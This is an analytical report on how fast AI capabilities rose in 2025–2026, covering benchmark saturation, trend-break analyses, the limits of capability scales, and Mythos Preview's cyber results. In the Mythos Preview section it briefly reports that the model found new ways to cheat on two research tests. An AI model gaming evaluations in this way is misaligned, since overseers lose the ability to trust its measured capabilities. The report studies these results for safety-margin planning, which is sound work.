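Scores on ARC-AGI-2 stayed low through mid-2025, when Claude Opus 4 reached 8.6% and o3 at high effort reached 6.5%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that that year's contest drew 1,455 teams, the best of which scored 24% on the private tasks. Many of the year's methods relied on what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its attempt at a single task.

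A year later the benchmark was close to saturation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the contest whose results came out on 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The entries ran on limited hardware without internet access, so their scores did not depend on budgets as large as o3-preview's.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several agents separately write and test programs for a puzzle, and another inspects their work and revises the answers. Frieder added faster text generation, better memory handling and some reinforcement learning, and concluded that no single component was responsible for the result. A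 67-point rise in the winning score in one year can therefore come from many ordinary improvements, at least if scores rise steeply with ability, as they probably do on this benchmark.

The contest also gave a reason for caution about what ARC-AGI-2 measures. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is about four times Claude Opus 4's 2025 score on a different set of tasks, though no one would call the small network more capable.

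ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. The results depend heavily on the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit the model's context window.

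In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of those two features on GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model on the test. In one of the games, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported similar differences for the next model, and Faisal gives the December scores:

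| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from a change of software, more than the released o3 gained over o1 on ARC-AGI-1. A developer that tested only with the standard harness would set *E*, the allowance for weak elicitation, far too low, and anyone who turned on two settings could get the other 37 points.

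More reasoning sometimes cost less. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. At higher effort, it solved the games in fewer moves and so needed fewer model calls. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested. The cost of a test is therefore a poor guide to how fully the test elicited a model's ability.

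### FrontierMath after o3

By the end of 2025 the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 scores of 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 on 12 June 2026, and the best score reached 94% by September. On 12 September, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem. This count includes any problem that some model had solved at least once, so it does not show that one model could solve them all in a single run. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. It had already begun a replacement, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that no one had solved as of August.

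Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores during 2026 came from changes to the benchmark. Epoch AI's early checks had found errors in about one problem in 20, but in 2026 an AI-assisted review, followed by human checking, found errors in 42%. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12. All models scored higher on it, though their ranking stayed much the same.

Epoch AI has not said how many correct answers it marked wrong because of faulty problems. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems were faulty. In the extreme case, if every answer to those problems was marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 57% on the old version, and the 40.7% score from late 2025 would correspond to about 71% of the sound problems.

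The faulty problems affect whether progress on FrontierMath appears to have sped up. Measured in log-odds, the reported scores rose about a third faster per month in 2026 than in the thirteen months after the benchmark's launch, but under the extreme assumption about the faulty problems, they rose about a third more slowly. The actual change in pace is probably between these estimates, so FrontierMath alone is weak evidence of an acceleration in 2026.

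### What the forecasters expected

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, formally forecast in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews this forecast and many others, and says it was more bullish than most. Models passed 32% a year early, and the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

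The forecast of 32% was too low even without the corrections to faulty problems, since models had already passed that score on the old version. But the corrections do weaken Todd's remark that models reached 94% more than three years early. A forecaster in 2025 had no reason to expect a corrected benchmark, and a score in the nineties may have been impossible on the uncorrected one.

Todd gives two reasons for the error. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's predictions lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. A level shift is hard to tell from a slope change when there is little data after the break. Second, Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is the same amount of progress as going from 10% to 20%. This rule works only for low scores, since a score of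 60% cannot double, but people were forecasting from low scores in 2025.

Other predictions in Todd's review were also too low. Todd expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. However, Todd's own forecast of six hours for the time horizon looked on track in October.

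The forecasting record for 2025 looks much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. The starting score listed in the survey was 2%, or 24% after o3. The median was also close on three other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where it was 20 points too low.

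That survey and Todd's review are compatible. The survey's forecasters looked one year ahead and could start from o3's announced score, so they only had to predict progress after the jump. A developer setting a margin after each new model is in a similar position, except that the relevant skill may be closer to the skills Cybench tests than to mathematics. Forecasts of longer leaps in mathematics did far worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054. OpenAI published a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

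## Trend breaks across many benchmarks, 2024–2026

A single benchmark can give a false picture of the pace of progress, as FrontierMath did with its faulty problems. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore looked for an acceleration on four broader measures. Three of the four showed strong evidence that progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared.

### Four measures and eight curves

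The first measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5. The second was METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale. Epoch built the other two for the study. One combined questions from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath, and the other used the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML. Both use the same kind of equation as the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks.

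Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Steady |
| Two lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A step, a new slope, or both |
| Bent line | Straight, with one bend if the data justify it | At most one change of slope |
| Line with a logarithm | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Speeds up, but more and more slowly |
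| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Speeds up at a constant rate |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ | Speeds up, by an amount that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*eᶜᵗ | Speeds up in proportion to the progress already made |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. The two separate lines did best across the three measures on which progress sped up. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, so the break was both a level shift and a slope change.

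Several of the accelerating curves fit the data almost as well as the two lines, so the study doesn't establish the exact shape. The shape matters for a safety margin. If progress follows two lines, *r*, the rate of progress in the margin formula, rises once and then stays constant, but if it follows a hyperbola, *r* keeps rising until no margin is wide enough.

Epoch also checked whether its choice of models had produced the result. If companies start releasing small upgrades more often, for instance, a list of record-setting models gets longer even when capability rises no faster. Epoch tried four ways of selecting the data, including one that filled in a value for every day between records, and the main conclusions held. But the comparison somewhat favours the two lines, because by 2026 Epoch knew that reasoning models were important and could sort the models accordingly, which a forecaster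 in mid-2024 could not have done.

The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning after the main training run, their models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and users could apply more computation to each answer. The study doesn't separate these changes.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any break hard to detect.

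The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Companies have worked hard on both, and computers can check the answers, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that other skills may not have accelerated as much. The cyberattack skills that red lines cover are probably among the faster-improving ones, since a program can check whether an exploit works. Checking a plan for making a pathogen is much harder, so the pace measured here is a weaker guide to biological risks.

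### From 6 points a year to 14

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the part of the study that used its own index. It found that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, Epoch's reasoning line stood at 137.3 and its older line at 132.6, a step of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older line would have reached about 144 if it had continued. The step accounts for less than 5 points of that 18-point gap, and the faster rate accounts for the rest, almost three times as much. More frequent testing can catch this kind of change in slope.

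The new rate has been nearly constant. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which does not support the curves in which progress keeps accelerating. The record did not rise in the summer of 2026, and by mid-August it was two points below the trend. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166, compared with 165.3 on Epoch's trend line extended to early September. Epoch had revised another model's score by about a point in the meantime, so the match is close but not exact.

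Lee also gives separate scores by field, and the gaps between them are larger than the margins by which most new records beat the old ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A developer who used the general score for a red line on programming would have rated GPT-6 Astra two points too high.

Non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. Their best score rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by 11 points a year from then to GPT-4.5. The average over the whole period, 6 points a year, does not show this change. The faster improvement in non-reasoning models suggests that reasoning models were only part of the cause of the overall acceleration.

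An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seems to support that view. It fitted two connected line segments to data on models from December 2021 to December 2025, with the date of the bend chosen to give the best fit. That date was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-mini. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it, and the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The interval for the date ended in August 2024, still before the first reasoning model.

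However, two segments that have to meet cannot represent a step. If scores jumped in the autumn of 2024, the best-fitting bend would come earlier, so that the second segment could reach the new level in time. A dating error may also have moved the bend earlier. The analysis dated a score of 132.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to May 2024, but Epoch's September 2026 data list a May version with 127.2 and a September version with 132.7, so the analysis apparently dated the stronger version four months too early. On METR's time horizons, Epoch found a smaller speed-up of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

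### How early o1 and GPT-4 arrived

The formula that AI Impacts used for older technologies converts these scores into years of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6 in September, 0.23 years later. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the discontinuity is

$$\frac{136.6 - 130.0}{6} - 0.23 \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

A forecaster in June 2024 would more likely have used 3 points a year, the rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that rate, o1-mini arrived about 2 years early. The full o1 followed in December with a score of 142.7, and its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost twice o1-mini's.

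| Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gain in points | Years early at 6 points a year | Years early at 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.1) | 2.0 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| o1, December 2024 | 12.7 | 1.6 (1.3 to 1.8) | 3.7 (3.1 to 4.1) |

The ranges in brackets reflect only Epoch's 90% interval for the new model's score. The old rate is at least as uncertain. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the true rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been anywhere from zero to about 7 points a year. All these figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate discontinuity, but several times the six months a developer might leave between tests.

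Epoch's September analysis includes a check that doesn't depend on the choice of an earlier model. Epoch drew a band around the older trend that should contain the next non-reasoning record nine times out of ten. When o1-mini, the first reasoning model, came out, the band ran from about 127.3 to 137.7, and o1-mini fell inside it. When o1, the second, came out three months later, the top of the band had risen to 139.2, but o1's whole interval, from 140.9 to 143.7, lay above it. So o1-mini could still have been an unusually good result on the old trend, but o1 almost certainly was not. Epoch could draw this band only afterwards, because it used non-reasoning models released as late as February 2025.

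The size of GPT-4's jump is harder to estimate, because Epoch's extended series has few earlier models. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. At the pre-bend slope of 8.3 points a year, GPT-4 arrived about seven weeks later than expected. However, the uncertainty intervals are wide, running from 104.3 to 122.2 for GPT-3.5 and from 114.6 to 132.7 for GPT-4. At the extremes, GPT-4 could have been 2.4 years early or 1.9 years late. The slope also depends partly on GPT-4 itself. The models before GPT-3.5 can't be used to estimate an independent rate, because the series begins only three months before GPT-3.5 and rises by almost 15 points in that time.

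GPT-4 was also close to the trend in METR's original figures. GPT-3, released in May 2020, had a time horizon of 0.15 minutes, and GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes. That is 5.2 doublings in 1,020 days, compared with the 1,011 days expected at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. GPT-4 may have seemed more abrupt because most people first used GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The same gain on Epoch's index would be about seven months ahead of trend if counted from that release.

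On METR's measure, o1 was barely a jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 19 minutes, and o1, six months later, had one of 39 minutes. That gain came one month earlier than expected from the long-run trend, whereas the gain between the same two models on Epoch's index came 1.6 years early. The amount of reasoning may explain part of the difference, since METR tested o1 at medium effort and Epoch's extended series lists it at high effort. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, where o1 may have improved less than it did in mathematics. A developer who used only one of these measures in late 2024 could have missed the jump or overestimated it.

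No later record on Epoch's index has brought a gain nearly as large as those of o1-mini and o1. The largest since then was GPT-5.5 Pro's gain of 3.2 points in April 2026, which came about a month earlier than the new rate of 14 points a year would predict. Smaller gains can still add up. In the six months ending with GPT-5.5 Pro, the record rose by 11.4 points, the largest six-month rise since o1, compared with an average of about 7. A developer who planned for only the average rise would have underestimated this one by more than 4 points.

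One company's models also advance less evenly than the overall frontier, because rivals release models in between. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.8 points, but it scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days before. It was between three and four months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's own models. A company's safety margin has to cover the larger of those two increases, which an internal index such as Anthropic's shows better than the public record.

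### METR's doubling times

METR's measure shows a similar speed-up, although the rate depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a new version of the test from January 2026, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests and retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The next table gives the horizon's doubling time, with intervals where METR published them.

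| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, the horizon has doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, so the new tasks did not create the speed-up. But the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, even though the two sets of models mostly overlapped. The estimated horizon fell by 35% for the original GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, an increase equal to almost three months of progress at the new rate. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two estimates of the doubling time over the whole period agree partly because METR kept the old results for the earliest models.

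The new software also changed the estimates for some models. On the old tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. METR found evidence that o3 and GPT-4o performed better with the old software, perhaps because of its prompts, but most of the other differences appear to be due to chance.

The additional long tasks made the newest results less uncertain. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest.

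In a note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measure thinks that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. According to the note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, a doubling every three and a half months.

The choice of statistical method matters more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% had less effect on older ones, so it also slightly reduced the measured growth. At one doubling every 89 days, a 20% error corresponds to only about a month of progress, and a twofold error, which is within METR's usual intervals, corresponds to three months.

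### Whether capability has a scale

Every calculation so far assumes that equal distances on a scale represent equal gains in capability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. A mathematics test lacks it too, unlike a temperature scale, on which each one-degree rise means the same amount of extra heat. Someone who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but nobody would say 50% better.

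Lewis's main example is that the same models improve steadily on Epoch's index but explosively on time horizon measured in hours. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. If capability were proportional to hours, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. Lewis considers this absurd, but grants that Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and that its estimate is very uncertain.

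| Measure | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 23.8 points | 5.0 points | 21% |
| Time horizon in minutes | 290 | 426 | 147% |
| Time horizon in doublings | 6.4 | 1.3 | 20% |

The disagreement disappears when the time horizon is measured in doublings. Lewis thinks the reason is general and has little to do with AI. The time people need for a task grows roughly exponentially with its difficulty, so a model that improves steadily will appear to handle exponentially longer tasks. A task's length in hours also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers completed some maintenance tasks about ten times as fast as the people METR had paid to attempt them.

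Agreement between the two measures doesn't prove that the intervals on either scale are right. The intervals on Epoch's index come from the assumption that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve. Under that assumption, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. If scores followed a straight line instead, the second rise would count as only about 1.7 times the first. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with its ends cut off, it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did.

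The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so using a different curve would leave the long-run trend much the same, but it might change the size of a single jump between two neighbouring models.

People's impressions can't settle the matter either. Many people were more impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet the second step was about twice as large by Ho and colleagues' method. Measured by time horizon, it was about 30 times as large in hours but slightly smaller in number of doublings. Epoch AI compared the two steps on the benchmarks people cared about at the time, found dramatic gains in both, and concluded that there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement.

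### Whether both measures share one artefact

Lewis also questions the acceleration itself. Since 2024, researchers have introduced many benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these, so the index may have shifted towards their strengths just as these models appeared. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. If Epoch's equation doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress would look faster after 2024.

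METR's test could have a similar flaw. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the test's three parts: SWAA, a set of small tasks in operating software; HCAST, harder software tasks; and RE-Bench, engineering problems from machine-learning research. SWAA makes up roughly the easiest quarter of the test. Longer tasks need many steps to succeed in a row, so they separate models more sharply, as the earlier 100-step example shows. Lewis argues that steady improvement would therefore seem to speed up when models moved from SWAA to HCAST. This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR marked all of its short tasks as successes.

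If both arguments are right, the same distortion affects both measures, so neither confirms the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, showed no acceleration, which fits this account and Epoch's explanation equally well.

The dates count against the argument that the change from SWAA to HCAST tasks was the main cause of the speed-up in METR's results. In Epoch's extended analysis, GPT-4 had an average score of 36% on METR's tasks in March 2023, well above the 25% at which the tasks change. The best score then rose only to 40% by April 2024, before reaching 56% with o1 in December. If the change of tasks were the main cause, the speed-up should have come about a year earlier. A weaker version of the argument could still hold, since longer HCAST tasks may separate models more sharply than shorter ones.

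ARC-AGI is a partial check on the argument about new benchmarks, because its tasks date from 2019. New benchmarks cannot have caused o1's jump on it, which came after years of little improvement by language models. But ARC-AGI tests reasoning, so the jump can't show that capability in general accelerated.

Lewis calls the case for an artefact "far from conclusive". The same pattern would appear if the newer benchmarks really had steeper slopes and Epoch's equation corrected for them properly. Lewis didn't try the more direct test of recalculating the index from older benchmarks alone, expecting that so little data would hide even a real change in trend. On the evidence so far, an artefact may well have exaggerated the speed-up, but it probably did not create all of it.

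### What doesn't depend on the scale

Lewis accepts that the measures put models in roughly the right order. A reader of Lewis's cross-post of the essay pointed out that Epoch's index and METR's time horizons correlate at 0.85, and Lewis agreed that this partly supports the idea of general capability. The order alone shows that o1 was unusual, because it scored higher than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten weeks later, and their intervals don't overlap. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change which model ranked higher.

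Lewis's objection doesn't affect the dates either. The frontier took 15 months to move from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 6 months to reach o1. Whether that counts as an acceleration depends on how far apart the models are, which is what Lewis doubts. But if a developer had set its warning level at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and harm had begun at the level of o1, it would have had six months to respond, whatever scale was used. The objection therefore applies less to a margin measured as the time between two tests than to one measured in points, although past intervals don't guarantee future ones.

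A failed forecast is also informative if the forecast and the result use the same scale. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, with 30 minutes expected by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The estimate is rough, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Even 8 minutes exceeds the level forecast for 2028, though minutes may be a poor unit of capability.

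A model's rank on an index is weak evidence of what it can do outside it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into one number. Red lines that name a specific ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help, already do this. Lewis likewise prefers narrow questions with several concrete indicators. For cyberattack risk, these include recorded incidents, newly reported software vulnerabilities, test results and the price of insurance.

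## Claude Mythos Preview and the months after it, 2026

Narrow indicators matter most when one dangerous skill improves faster than a model's general score. The clearest candidate for such a jump since o3 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Some measures show a large jump from Opus 4.6, while others show a gain close to the existing trend.

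### The bend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch's index.

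To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the models that had set a record among its own, chose a break date, and fitted one line before the break and another after it. It then calculated

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per year after the break}}{\text{points per year before the break}}$$

Anthropic tried three break dates, matching the three models before Mythos Preview, and found that the new rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old rate. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The new rate differs so much between the two because the later break leaves only two months and one new model after it, too little to tell a faster trend from a one-off step. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

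The distance above the old line is easier to interpret. Anthropic reported it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above it, within the usual error. Measured the same way, o1 was about 1.3 years ahead of the older trend line on Epoch's public index, partly because that line rose by only about 6 points a year. A five-month jump would still use up most of a margin designed to last six months.

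The 5.8 points are uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. The company refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the model's score varied widely. Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a good deal.

Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the tests it normally tracks, but acknowledged that these are also a selection. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index, the AECI, contains more programming and long tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, the AECI is a better guide than Epoch's index to the skills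 needed for cyberattacks, but not to general capability, where it is worse.

Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains to human research. In interviews with the company, the people involved said they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. External reviewers saw more of the details, but everyone else has to take the explanation on trust. Even if it is right, it doesn't show whether faster progress will follow, because a human discovery can produce a single step or start a period of faster progress, as the ceramic superconductors did in 1987.

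Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and six weeks before the Mythos Preview announcement. The two public dates are 61 days apart, but for risks inside the company, such as theft or the model's own behaviour, the relevant gap was at most 19 days.

### The same upgrade on different tests

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on specific tasks. The last row of the table comes from METR.

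| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known software flaws | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | Reliable |
| Compiler-writing task, complex tests passed | 66% | 77% |
| Speed-up of a language model's training code | 34× | 52× |
| Insights rediscovered in an unpublished research problem | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
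| METR's 50% time horizon | 12 hours | At least 16 hours |

CyberGym consists of 1,507 tasks based on flaws in real open-source software. The 16-point gain halved the failure rate, which is a good result but not much of a break with the past. The Firefox result looks like a new ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the browser's flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from the same flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed, and Mythos Preview succeeded reliably on it, though the test removed some of the browser's protections.

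All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the contrast. Suppose an exploit needed twelve steps, and a model's chance of getting each one right equalled its CyberGym score. A modest gain per step would then raise the chance of getting all twelve right thirteenfold, from 0.8% to 11%, which is still far from reliable. Either the abilities that exploits require improved more than CyberGym scores did, or a few hard steps had been stopping Claude Opus 4.6.

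The 250 attempts in the Firefox test also provide less independent evidence than they appear to, because almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. The success rate therefore depended heavily on whether a model could exploit those two. When Anthropic reran the test without them, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across both versions it exploited four different flaws, while Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The increase from one to four is probably a fairer measure of the jump than the change in success rate.

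Results depend heavily on which flaws the test includes. When Anthropic removed the two most exploitable ones, the test became harder for the best model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, succeeded more often. After reading a few records, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had identified those two flaws as promising and spent its effort on them without success.

A developer following only CyberGym would have had little warning of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, but these scores do not show how close a model is to writing working exploits. To estimate that, the developer would have needed to measure progress on the separate stages of an exploit. Such scoring is possible, since the Firefox test gave half marks for partial control of the program.

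On one of the research tasks, which asks models to make a language model's training code run faster, the previous upgrade brought the larger gain. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved an average speed-up of 16.5×, Claude Opus 4.6 doubled that to 34×, and Mythos Preview then raised it by about half. On the compiler task, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored slightly lower than its predecessor, so some of Mythos Preview's gain only reversed that drop. Mythos Preview also found new ways to cheat on two of the tests. Anthropic excluded the attempts its checks had flagged, and people reviewed the best scores.

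### Hacking tests at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had tracked their cyberattack skills long enough to establish a trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a time horizon like METR's, but for self-contained hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what newer models can do.

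In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, then far exceeded both trends.

The revision in February would have mattered for a safety margin even without those two models. The horizon grows 1.7-fold in half a year if it doubles every eight months, and 2.4-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A developer who had set a margin in November would have found in February that it allowed much too little for ordinary progress.

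AISI could not say exactly how far the new models were ahead of the earlier trend. If time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, they would have reached about 40 minutes when Mythos Preview came out. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

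Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon of eight hours. A model that succeeds on 61% of such tasks would get six out of six about one time in twenty. AISI also had few timings from human experts for these tasks, so some may take experts less time than it estimated. The two models were almost certainly above the trend, but it is unclear by how much.

AISI also runs longer simulations, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to attack a small, undefended company network that has already been breached. In April, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, but chance could easily produce that difference. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

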